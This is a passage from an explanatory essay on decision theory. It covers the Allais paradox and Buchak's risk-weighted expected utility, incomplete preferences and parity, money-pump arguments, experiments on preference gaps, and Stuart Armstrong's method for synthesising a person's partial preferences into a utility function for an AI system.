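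Some defenders add that the Allais preferences may not violate the axiom. Drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain million brings regret, or at least a loss that the same ticket in Q2 does not involve. If the outcome in Q1 is "nothing, and regret", the two choices no longer have the same structure and the contradiction disappears. This is plausible for someone who cares about regret. But if theorists may redescribe outcomes whenever they meet a violation, they can make any preferences consistent with the axioms. There must be limits on which differences between outcomes count, and the axioms do not supply them.

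Buchak rejects both defences. Her argument starts from two people who would each rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theorists have to say that, for both people, the second $50 adds less utility than the first. This is right for Alice, but it seems to misdescribe Bob's reasons, which concern the gamble as a whole and not the value of any sum of money.

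The economist Matthew Rabin showed that the description also implies a level of caution that hardly anyone has. If someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich or poor she was, then on this theory she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount.

Buchak concludes that utilities and probabilities do not settle what a rational person should choose. She also has to decide how far to give up a better guaranteed minimum for a chance of something more. In Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a function r represents this decision by turning each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. The value of a gamble with two outcomes is

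u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome. With more outcomes, each further step up counts according to r of the probability of getting at least that far. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives improvements less weight than their probability, and the less likely they are, the more she discounts them.

With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the Allais preferences come out as follows:

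- P1 is worth 1.
- Q1 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.
- P2 is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- Q2 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

So P1 beats Q1, and Q2 beats P2. Reducing the chance of at least $1 million from 100% to 99% lowers a gamble's value by 0.0199 for each unit of utility, but reducing the chance of a prize from 11% to 10% lowers it by only 0.0021. On Buchak's account, the last 89 tickets matter to the decision, although they carry the same prize in both gambles of each pair, because in the first pair they make a guaranteed million possible.

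The best-known objection to theories of this kind is that people who follow them may change their minds in predictable ways. Suppose the person with these numbers has taken P1, and then learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven. With P1 she will now get $1 million, worth 1. With Q1 she would have ten chances in eleven of $5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she would now like to swap. If she had learned that her ticket was one of the other 89, she wouldn't have minded swapping, because P1 and Q1 give the same prize for those tickets. So she chose P1 over Q1 although she could foresee that she would find Q1 at least as good whatever she learned, which an expected-utility maximiser would never do.

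Defenders of such theories can reply that she did well to judge the gambles by the possibilities open when she chose, and that nothing obliges her to adopt her later point of view in advance. But the objection does show that caring about guarantees has a drawback, since she may have to bind herself to a plan to carry it out. Someone might reasonably accept that drawback for the sake of the guarantee, so independence, though a very convenient assumption, looks less secure as a requirement on everyone than complete calculation or consistent description would be.

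### What the numbers do not show

The dispute affects what we can infer from Nora's choice between lasagne and the gamble. If she maximises expected utility, her indifference at a 0.7 chance of curry puts lasagne 70% of the way from soup to curry. If she is like Buchak's cautious gambler, with r(p) = p², the same indifference puts lasagne 49% of the way, because 0.7² = 0.49. Her answer to this one question fits both descriptions. Buchak proves that a full enough set of preferences over gambles would distinguish the two descriptions, but only for someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms of Buchak's theory.

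Even a complete record of such preferences may not reveal how intensely Nora feels about the meals. Allais thought that people have intensities of preference that exist apart from any gamble, and in 1952 he tried to measure them by questionnaire. He asked respondents, for example, whether their preference for inheriting 10 million francs over inheriting nothing was stronger than their preference for inheriting 150 million over 10 million. He denied that the utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem measured these intensities. Many of his opponents agreed, but because they thought the utilities were only a convenient summary of preferences over gambles. On either view, a utility of 0.7 for lasagne does not mean that Nora would get 0.7 units of enjoyment from it.

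These utilities also can't be compared between people. Nora's colleague Ivo ranks the meals as she does and is also indifferent between lasagne and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of curry and a 0.3 chance of soup. One portion of curry and one of lasagne are left. If each person's scale runs from 0 for soup to 1 for curry, the utilities add up to 1.7 whoever gets the curry. But Ivo's scale could also run from 0 to 10, since multiplying all his utilities by ten leaves his preferences unchanged. The total is then 10.7 if he gets the curry and 8 if Nora does. Ivo's preferences over meals and gambles would be the same whether he loved curry or merely disliked it less than the other meals.

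## Incomplete preferences

As long as Nora had never compared lasagne with the omelette, no utility function could represent her ranking of the canteen's meals. She could probably compare them in a minute if the curry ran out, but other pairs may be harder to compare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness themselves. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) quotes them as allowing that it might be more realistic to suppose that a person sometimes can neither say which of two things she prefers nor say that they are equally desirable.

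The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts gaps by how the person could close them:

- Reflection or more information would settle the comparison in one way. Nora may like pasta more than eggs, in which case she only has to notice that this ranks lasagne above the omelette.
- The comparison could be settled in several ways. Nora might come to prefer spending her cigarette money on a bicycle or on a holiday, depending on what she comes to care about more, and nothing in her present attitudes determines which.
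- Nothing would settle it. Someone may be unable to say whether she would rather the world lost the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, however long she thinks about it.

These differences matter to anyone trying to learn what Nora values. She already has a preference about the omelette, which a question can reveal, but she may form one about the bicycle only because someone asks. If she has to answer about the pyramids and the panda, her answer may not represent any preference. Many gaps in her preferences are harmless, though. If Nora knows she wants curry, she can order lunch without ranking the other meals.

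### The small-improvement argument

The small-improvement argument is meant to show that some gaps are not ties. Suppose that Nora's colleague Ivo could leave the office to become a lawyer or a clarinettist, a pair of careers that comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The argument has three premises:

1. Ivo prefers neither career to the other.
2. He prefers the legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary to the legal career without it.
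3. He does not prefer the legal career with the extra $1,000 to the musical career.

Suppose he was indifferent between the two original careers. Then the original legal career would be exactly as good, to him, as the musical career. The better-paid legal career is better, to him, than the original legal career, so by transitivity it would also be better than the musical career, which contradicts premise 3. So he was not indifferent, and since he had no preference either way, his preferences are incomplete. Nora, by contrast, finds two brands of cigarettes equally good, so a few pence off either brand would decide her choice.

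Someone could avoid the conclusion by denying that indifference is transitive. Denying this is plausible when the improvement is too small to notice, such as one more grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but Ivo notices a $1,000 improvement.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the argument was applied to preferences before it was applied to value. Leonard Savage hinted at the preference version in 1954, and Duncan Luce presented it in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa. In the 1980s Derek Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Raz applied the argument to the value of options. Most of the later dispute is about which career is better, and only indirectly about which one Ivo prefers.

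### Four readings of the gap

One response is that the legal career is better, the musical one is better, or they are exactly equal, and Ivo can't tell which. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) answers this with an example in *The Possibility of Parity*. A person who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. She has all the relevant information, and she is the authority on how things taste to her, so it is hard to see what she could be ignorant of.

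The career example supports Chang less strongly, because nobody has that kind of authority over which career is better. Chang replies that people reach such judgements after long and careful comparison, and that anyone who calls them mistaken has to explain why the mistake is so common. The appeal to ignorance is also harder to make about preferences. Ivo doesn't know how either career would turn out, but that doesn't show he has a preference he is unaware of, since it could be why he hasn't formed one.

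Raz himself thinks the careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equally good, and they do not compare in any other way.

Chang accepts that none of the three usual relations holds but thinks the options can still be comparable through a fourth relation, being "on a par". The argument starts from Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, nor do they seem equally creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang holds that one small change in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable to each sculptor in the series, up to and including Michelangelo.

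This looks worryingly similar to the argument that nobody is bald because losing one hair never makes anyone bald. Chang denies that the two arguments work in the same way, but critics have argued that they do.

The philosopher John Broome thinks that vagueness explains all such cases. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter in a 2022 collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, he treats "better" as a vague word like "bald" or "red". If the legal career improved gradually from wretched to splendid, it would start out definitely worse than the musical career and end up definitely better, with borderline cases in between. On this view, it is never definitely true that neither career is better and that they are also not equally good.

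Broome once supported this with his collapsing principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample by Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays but doesn't otherwise care about their size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which would make France definitely large.

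Broome relies more on the fact that the legal career seems to get closer to beating the musical one as it improves through the doubtful zone. Vagueness accounts for this, because the legal career is ahead on more and more ways of making "better" precise. If the careers were definitely incomparable throughout part of the zone, improving the legal career there would seem to bring it no closer. Broome admits that this argument is not conclusive either, since something else could explain the gradation.

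### A set of utility functions

On all of these readings except ignorance, Ivo has no single correct ranking of the careers. Decision theorists can still represent his preferences with a set of utility functions. X is at least as good as Y if and only if every function in the set gives X at least as high a utility as Y. If some functions rank X higher and others rank Y higher, he neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Nielsen and Rigotti trace this approach for gambles to a 1962 paper by the mathematician Robert Aumann.

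Suppose that two functions represent Ivo's preferences. The first gives more weight to security and the second to how absorbing the work is.

| Career | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Law with an extra $1,000 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Music | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Both functions rank the better-paid legal career above the ordinary one, so he prefers it. They rank law and music differently, and the pay rise doesn't change this, because it adds only 0.02 to law's score and music is ahead by 0.40 on the second function. These three results are the premises of the small-improvement argument. A large enough improvement would change the result. If a legal career with long holidays for playing the clarinet scored 0.75 on both functions, he would prefer it to music.

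Ivo could complete his preferences by choosing weights for the two functions. With equal weights, music gets 0.55 and law 0.45. With a weight of 0.8 on the first function, law gets 0.54 and music 0.46. But his present preferences don't favour any particular weights, so anyone who chooses them for him adds to his preferences. Other ways of filling gaps do this too, including one proposed by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong.

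The method extends to gambles if each function ranks them by expected utility. For gambles over finitely many outcomes, a suitable set of functions exists if and only if the preferences form a preorder and satisfy independence and continuity (here, the version about limits). Danan (2022) states this result in *Partial Utilitarianism* and credits it to Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells (1998) and to Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004).

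A set of utility functions can imply preferences that are hard to see by comparing outcomes one at a time. In the philosopher Caspar Hare's puzzle, a coin toss decides between two incommensurable outcomes. Suppose the first gamble gives Ivo law with an extra $1,000 on heads and a slightly improved musical career on tails. The improved musical career is worth 0.42 on one function and 0.72 on the other. The second gamble gives him ordinary music on heads and ordinary law on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, he has no preference between the two results. Yet he prefers the first gamble, because its expected utility is 0.52 on both functions and the second's is 0.50. Hare also thinks Ivo should choose the first, since it offers the same two careers with the same chances, each slightly improved.

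When the utility functions in a set rank two careers differently, the careers may be on a par or may be impossible to compare. If these are different attitudes, the set doesn't distinguish them, and this limitation matters to Chang.

### Choosing without a best option

Ivo may still have to choose. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards for choosing from a menu. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. When preferences are complete, the same options meet both standards, because any option that isn't worse than another must be at least as good. When preferences are incomplete, an option can be maximal without being optimal. If Ivo's menu is law, law with an extra $1,000, and music, ordinary law is neither optimal nor maximal, since he prefers the better-paid version. The better-paid version and music are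 both maximal, because he doesn't prefer any other option to either of them, but neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other.

If only an optimal choice is justified, Ivo can't justify choosing any of the careers. That seems too strict, since he has good reasons for two of them. If a maximal choice is enough, he may choose either music or law with the extra $1,000. Chang takes an intermediate view, that a choice must be justified by some positive comparison, and she counts parity as one. So Ivo may choose either career if they are on a par, but if they are truly incomparable, he can't make an objectively rational choice.

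Accepting maximal choices also means we can infer less from them. If Ivo becomes a clarinettist, we can infer only that he doesn't prefer law to music, not that he regards music as at least as good as law.

### Can a trader exploit Ivo?

The main argument that rational preferences must be complete is that incomplete ones expose a person to losses. Let A be the ordinary legal career, A-plus the one with the extra $1,000, and B the musical career. Ivo starts with A-plus.

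1. A trader offers him B in exchange. He doesn't regard B as worse, so he may accept.
2. The trader offers him A in exchange for B. He doesn't regard A as worse than B, so he may accept again.
3. He now has A, although he could have kept A-plus, which he prefers.

The trader could then charge him a small fee to get A-plus back, and start again.

The argument resembles the better-known one against cyclic preferences but is weaker. A person with cyclic preferences wants each exchange enough to pay for it. Ivo has no more reason to accept the first two offers than to refuse them, so his preferences allow the loss without requiring it. A defender of completeness can reply that a rational person's preferences should rule out such a loss.

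Ivo can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option he has already turned down. After giving up A-plus for B, he refuses A and keeps B, which is not worse than anything he has had. This policy never stops him from accepting an offer better than his current option. If the offer were worse than something he had turned down, then by transitivity his current option would be worse than that too, and the policy would already have stopped him from choosing it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has defended a policy of this kind, which avoids the loss while leaving preferences incomplete.

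Johan Gustafsson, who defends completeness, objects that what is rational now should depend only on what can still happen. Suppose Ivo and a friend have the same preferences, and both have B and can swap it for A. The policy forbids Ivo to swap because he once turned down A-plus, but it allows his friend, who never had that chance, to swap even though both face the same future. Ivo can answer that his history matters because the first exchange was part of a plan. As with Buchak's cautious gambler, the strength of this answer depends on how strong the case is for sticking to plans.

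Broome's chapter gives limited support to that case. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving occupied France to join the Free French. Suppose the student turns down a fairly safe route to Britain, and the next day accepts a more dangerous one. Broome thinks it is irrational to drop an intention without reconsidering it, so the student should not drift into the second choice. But if staying and leaving are definitely incommensurate, he may reconsider and leave anyway, perhaps without doing anything wrong, even though he ends up with a worse route than the one he turned down. Chang's idea of commitment offers more protection, because the student can give himself a new reason to stay by committing himself to his mother. Broome replies that a person with such commitments can still face incommensurate options.

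Another objection is that the policy gradually makes an agent with incomplete preferences act as if they were complete. Once Ivo has given up A-plus for B, he refuses A just as he would if he ranked B above A. This is true, but the ranking he seems to have depends on the order of the offers. If he had started with a musical career slightly better than B and swapped it for A, he would refuse to trade A for B. No single complete ranking made before the offers could explain both refusals.

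On the vagueness reading, we don't need the policy to say that Ivo went wrong. The first exchange was right only if B was at least as good as A-plus, and the second only if A was at least as good as B. Both can't be true, because A would then be at least as good as A-plus, which is better than A. So however we make "better" precise, at least one of the exchanges was a mistake, although it may be indefinite which one.

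The argument gives Ivo a reason to remember what he has turned down. It shows that his preferences must be complete only if we also accept Gustafsson's principle that the past is irrelevant, and that principle is at least as disputable as completeness.

### Telling gaps from ties in experiments

Experimenters have trouble observing gaps in preferences, because someone with no preference who has to choose will still choose something. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) therefore looked for more ties than complete preferences would produce. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. One urn held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The other held a known mixture, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls over 21 decisions. In each decision, participants could pick an urn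 or say that they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device picked for them.

Someone who values the unknown urn like a 42% chance of winning should prefer the known urn when its chance of winning is above 42% and the unknown urn when it is below. Whatever value she puts on the unknown urn, she can be indifferent at most once as the known urn's chance changes. The researchers excluded 20 of the 55 participants for making plainly inferior choices in the first or last decision. Of the remaining 35, 23% never chose indifference, 29% chose it once, and 48% chose it at least twice. When a sure payment of €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, 90% of another group chose indifference at most once, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the first result.

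Repeated requests for the random device could also come from people who like to randomise as a hedge when they don't know the odds. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), adds an experiment to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences. Of the participants who had shown the unusual pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked randomising. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations.

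These gaps came from not knowing the odds, so they are weak evidence of whether people know what they value. Nielsen and Rigotti tested for gaps from both sources. They asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer that they didn't know. The researchers used the answers to estimate each person's preferences and paid some participants according to what the estimates predicted they would choose in another question. The estimates left out "don't know" answers, so participants had a reason to give them when unsure.

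In all, 39% answered "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3.3 comparisons each. Participants also seemed to distinguish not knowing from indifference:

- When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said that they didn't know.
- In a separate group of 200, the researchers hid some of the prizes. When two gambles differed only in which unknown prize they included, 36% said that they didn't know.
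- "Don't know" answers tended to concern gambles with very different prizes, while ties tended to concern similar ones.

Uncertainty about the odds made little difference. Among new participants who were told the exact probabilities, 37% still said "don't know" at least once. This suggests that people's preferences have gaps, in this case about how much risk they would accept for a larger prize.

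The same 639 people also made the comparisons without the option to answer "the same" or "don't know". In 14% of the cases where they had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble, and 95% of the participants did so at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals come from gaps in their preferences that people are unaware of. The reversals clustered on the comparisons that other participants said they couldn't make, which fits this explanation. But over dozens of questions, ordinary mistakes would also lead most people to reverse at least one choice, so the 95% is weaker evidence of incomplete preferences than the 39%.

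Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, criticise the payment method because it doesn't guarantee that honest answers are in a participant's interest, and because someone who would like to randomise cannot teach the algorithm to do so. In their own experiment, participants bet on which of two shapes was larger and could mix the two bets. For each bet, participants also gave a number or a range for the chance of winning the same prize that would be worth as much to them as the bet. Many choices fitted standard expected utility. Those that did not were often inconsistent even with very general theories that assume complete preferences, including theories that allow for mixing bets.

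Other experiments let people postpone a choice. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that, for most participants who sometimes deferred, transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than utility maximisation did. A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, but only if they are transitive, a limit that also applies to a single utility function. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found incompleteness and intransitivity together in the choices under uncertainty it analysed.

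## Building one utility function from partial comparisons

Ivo's preferences did not include the weights needed to rank law against music. In 2019, Stuart Armstrong proposed a procedure for filling such gaps. It combines the limited comparisons a person makes mentally into a single utility function over possible worlds, where each world is a whole history of the universe. An AI system could then pursue that function on the person's behalf.

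### Comparisons made in thought

Armstrong starts from a person's thoughts because he had helped to prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what she prefers and how rational she is. His basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison a person makes within one mental model between situations that differ in one respect. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of wanting to see a film with a friend rather than alone. The model contains the film, the person and the friend's presence or absence, and almost everything else could change without affecting the comparison. Each partial preference has a weight for how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong acknowledges that he chooses to count these judgements as preferences and that others need not do the same.

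People have only a few such models in mind at any moment, so the procedure also uses the answers they would give to hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short and not too strange, because a long conversation can create preferences as well as reveal them. Some answers involve small calculations. In *simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong asks whether a valuable relic from Notre-Dame would be worth a life. He decides that it would not, after considering the pleasure millions of people would take in it, the fact that they would still have the rest of the cathedral, and the value of the years someone would lose. He counts this as several partial preferences.

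### From a preorder to scores

Armstrong's first definition covered only pairs of worlds that were alike in every other respect, such as one with a chocolate ice cream and one with a kick in the groin. This could not express "the more people smile, the better", which ranks many worlds at once. He therefore modelled a partial preference as a preorder, and turned it into scores in three steps:

1. Merge the members of each cycle into one point. If someone thinks that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise round the coast, she eventually returns to the first city. In a preorder, transitivity makes all the cities in such a cycle equally good, so they share a score.
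2. Separate the remaining worlds into chains, with no comparisons between one chain and another.
3. Space the worlds in each chain two points apart, centred on zero. Worlds that the preference does not mention get zero.

If the ranking branches, a more general version chooses the scores by minimising the squared differences in score between neighbours, with the total of the differences fixed. When G and H are both better than F but have never been compared, the procedure gives them the same score, as if they had been judged equally good.

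Suppose A is worse than B, B than C, and C than D, and that separately X is worse than Y, and Y than Z. A reader of Armstrong's proposal added two near-copies of X, which differ from it by the position of an atom and are very slightly worse:

| World | A | B | C | D | X″ | X′ | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | | | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Score after | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

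Adding the copies raises Z's utility above D's, although the person's view of Z and D has not changed. *categorial preferences and utility functions*, a reply to Armstrong, attributes this to the centring. Adding worlds to the bottom of a chain raises the utilities of the other worlds in it, however little the person cares about the differences between the added worlds.

Armstrong answered that one partial preference should contain only comparisons of equal weight. The preference about the atom then becomes a separate one, which scores X″, X′ and X at −2, 0 and 2 but has a tiny weight, so it cannot move Z above D. But this works only if the copies X′ and X″ also share X's place in the original chain. If they count as unmentioned there, they get zero, which puts them almost two points above X, even though they barely differ from it. The method therefore needs a way to recognise that X and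 its copies are practically the same world, and Armstrong's full proposal leaves that kind of grouping to machine learning.

Another reader pointed out that centring can also equate good worlds with terrible ones. Someone might prefer more social connection when everyone's basic needs are met, and a better safety net when she lives in extreme poverty. These preferences concern different worlds, so they form separate chains, and centring gives each chain an average of zero. Armstrong answered by adding a third preference, that poverty is worse than having one's needs met. That is reasonable, but it means that missing or mistaken comparisons can make the scores wrong.

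By September 2019 Armstrong had decided that preorders allowed too many structures. In *Toy model piece #4* (2019), he defined a partial preference by a one-to-one map that changes a world in one respect, for instance by removing one person from it. Applying the map repeatedly produces only chains and cycles, so the branching case cannot arise. Under this definition, someone who prefers apples to both bananas and peaches has two partial preferences.

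### Combining the scores

Armstrong first tried the obvious way to combine partial preferences, multiplying each set of scores by its weight and adding them up, but found that it fails. For example, with A now the best world, five partial preferences of weight 1 might rank A over B, A over C, B over C, B over D and B over E. Each adds half a point to the better world's score and subtracts half a point from the worse one's. A wins two comparisons and scores 1. B wins three and loses one, so it also scores 1, although the only direct comparison between them favours A. If B also beat a sixth world, it would score higher than A.

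Adding up the scores from each comparison also counts some information twice. Preferring A to B and B to C puts A one point above C. Including the preference for A over C, which already follows from the other two, widens the gap to two points.

Armstrong's replacement treats each weight as a target for the gap in utility between two worlds. It picks the utilities that minimise the squared departures from these targets, with each departure multiplied by the weight of its preference. A weak preference therefore has a small target, and missing that target matters less. Armstrong thinks the two usually go together in people.

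For A over B, B over C and A over C, let x be the gap between A and B, and y the gap between B and C. The gap between A and C is then x + y. With all three weights equal to 1, the procedure minimises

(1 − x)² + (1 − y)² + (1 − x − y)².

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to x and y are both zero, so 2x + y = 2 and x + 2y = 2. This gives x = y = 2/3 and a gap of 4/3 between A and C. The direct comparison of A with C now narrows the gap from 2 instead of widening it. This makes sense, because the comparison's weight of 1 suggests that the person prefers A to C by less than 2. In the example with five preferences, D and E end up one point below B, and A is back above B.

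The new method can still overturn a direct comparison, though less easily. Suppose A is judged better than B and better than each of four other worlds. B is compared with each of the four only indirectly, through a different intermediate world that is judged worse than B but better than that one of the four. All 13 comparisons have weight 1 and are consistent with A being the best, yet the minimum puts B 1/7 of a point above A. This happens because the comparisons are consistent in order but not in distance. Two steps of 1 put B two points above each of the four worlds, while the direct comparisons put A only one point above them. The method treats the strength of a judgement as a measurement of distance, and people may not judge strength that consistently.

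### Preferences about preferences

In *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), Armstrong tries the method on an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot thinks it is bad for an egg to move along the belt, but has never compared eggs on the belt with eggs elsewhere. When no comparison links two groups of worlds, the method gives both groups the same average score. Eggs at the start of the belt therefore get a positive score, which Armstrong admits is odd.

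The robot's meta-preferences (preferences about its own preferences) remove the oddity by changing the weights of its other preferences. One is that only preferences involving the bins should count, and it is strong enough to reduce the weights of the belt preferences to zero. Another is that the robot should treat eggs and cubes alike. It is weaker, so it brings the weights of the egg and cube preferences closer together without making them equal.

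The same mechanism could apply to Nora. Suppose her preference for the packet has a weight of 3, her preference for quitting has a weight of 2, and her wish not to want cigarettes has a weight of 1.5. If the weight of that wish is subtracted from the weight of her preference for the packet, the result is 1.5 and quitting wins. With a weaker wish, the packet might still win.

Meta-preferences can also be about the synthesis. For instance, the robot might want to give less weight to preferences that it reports inconsistently. To avoid loops, each meta-preference may refer only to those ranked below it. Armstrong leaves out preferences that refer to themselves, such as a simple wish to give less weight to all simple wishes.

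People's meta-preferences probably don't deserve this much influence. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, warns that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if someone acted on them. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a similar worry, and Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to the person's ordinary preferences. But then the designer decides whose meta-preferences to trust, which the procedure was supposed to leave to the person.

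### Unfamiliar cases

Dai also doubted that anyone could extend partial preferences to every possible world. He values positive conscious experiences, but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should be able to generalise partial preferences. Dai thought this case needed philosophical work instead, and that an AI system might first have to learn how people do philosophy. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this, but thought the difficulty lay in an earlier stage of his proposal, the one that connects the concepts in a person's head to things in the world.

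Moving the problem to an earlier stage doesn't make it easier. In an example from the discussion of *Some Comments*, one person wants to stay healthy and another wants to preserve her body as it is. With today's medicine they may want the same treatments, but if technology let people become cyborgs, the first might happily do so and the second would refuse. A person's present choices may not show which of these preferences she has, and she may not know either.

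Armstrong points out that people who call a product "natural" may mean that it is healthy, traditional or non-polluting, and that a product can have one of these qualities without the others. His more disturbing example is a species bred to want to be slaves, though its members don't enjoy slavery. Most objections to slavery rely on coercion, which is absent here. Armstrong thinks people have no preference about many such cases. He would give less weight to judgements about them, and would rather steer the future away from worlds where moral categories no longer fit clearly.

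By 2022 Armstrong was working on this problem at a company called Aligned AI. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), another podcast interview, he describes an AI system trained on pictures of smiling faces labelled "happy" and unsmiling faces labelled "sad", with the labels written on the pictures. The training data fit either goal, classifying the faces or classifying the words. Given a smiling face with "sad" written on it, the system should generate both interpretations. Armstrong reported that ordinary training methods could do this for images. He expected the approach to help with human values too, but said this was mostly a question for experiments.

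### No answer to check against

There may be no fact about the right way to combine someone's preferences, whereas with pictures a person can at least say which interpretation she meant. Armstrong accepts this, and speaks of constructing the utility function rather than discovering it. He aims for an adequate result, and expects many procedures to produce one. In his example, an AI system that gave equal weight to the total and the average welfare of a population might create a very different future from one that split the weight 45 to 55. He thinks people who are unsure how to balance the two should find both futures about equally acceptable.

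This may be true of small changes in weight, but the near-copies of X show that apparently trivial choices can also reverse a ranking. We need a standard from outside the procedure to judge whether the result is still adequate. Armstrong knows this, and suggests checking the final function against broader judgements about what would be a disaster.

The lack of a right answer also affects how much of the procedure people should design by hand. *Some Comments* compares Armstrong's proposal to early image recognition, where large models with plenty of computing power eventually did better than carefully designed features. Armstrong replied in the Future of Life Institute interview that researchers could see when an image classifier was wrong. No such test exists for a synthesis of someone's values, so he adds restrictions by hand to rule out bad results, such as oversimplified values.

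Asking the person to approve the result would not settle the matter either. Armstrong expects people to reject almost any account of their values that a machine gives them, partly because it came from a machine. He jokes that "the best synthesis process is the one that wasn't used". In 2019 he estimated about a 10% chance that the whole approach would lead to safe AI, but a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

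### Keeping the gaps

A more basic objection is that a utility function may be the wrong thing to produce. Armstrong wants one mainly for stability. He thinks that people without a utility function lose value needlessly, and that their preferences drift with the order in which options come up. Ivo's policy of remembering what he has turned down addresses the needless losses but not the drift. Ivo may not mind the drift, and Armstrong allows that a utility function could take the order into account. But a complicated enough utility function can represent almost any behaviour. One that gives 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any of them works just like a list of prohibitions, so calling it a utility function adds little.

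Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, record partial comparisons without completing the ranking. For each feature of the options, a CP-net specifies which value the person prefers, other things equal, and which other features that preference depends on. Suppose Nora's lunch has a main course, a drink and a dessert. Other things equal, she prefers curry to an omelette and fruit to cake. She prefers water to coffee if the main course is curry, but coffee to water if it is an omelette.

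One lunch is better than another if a series of single improvements leads from the second to the first. Nora can improve an omelette with water and cake by changing the cake to fruit and then the omelette to curry, so curry with water and fruit is better. But no such series connects curry, water and cake with curry, coffee and fruit. The first has the better drink and the second has the better dessert. The network doesn't specify which matters more, but Armstrong's method would still give both lunches a number.

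*The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences* (McGeachie, 2007) shows how to add trade-offs to a CP-net when the person can state them. If someone repainting a house says that colour is five times as important as price, McGeachie takes this to mean that utility rises five times as fast with better colour as with better price. A similar statement about drinks and desserts would settle Nora's choice of lunch. McGeachie also builds utility functions from such statements, and these rank even pairs that the person never mentioned. To leave some pairs unranked, one can use several utility functions instead, as *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders* (Pivato, 2012) does for incomplete information about the strength of preferences.

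The better approach depends partly on who makes the final choice. McGeachie imagines a shopping program that narrows down a list of laptops while its user works out what he wants. The program can leave some laptops unranked against each other because the user will choose. A system that has to act without asking could still pick any option that is not worse than another, or avoid actions that would make the alternatives unavailable. It needs a rule for acting when the known preferences don't settle the choice, but that rule need not be part of the description of what the person values.

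## Preferences revealed by choices

Armstrong begins with people's thoughts, but economists have mostly begun with behaviour. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to a person on the basis of her choices, and the name "revealed preference theory" covers three different things, which Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates:

- a research programme that develops tools for testing whether choices fit a utility function, and for constructing one that fits
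- a claim about evidence, that economists should use only choices to find out about preferences
- a claim about what preferences are, that in economics they are nothing more than patterns of choice.

An economist might rely on choices alone, perhaps to keep economics distinct from psychology, and still think that those choices reflect something in people's minds. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, note that the word "revealed" suggests this, since what a choice reveals should be something other than the choice.

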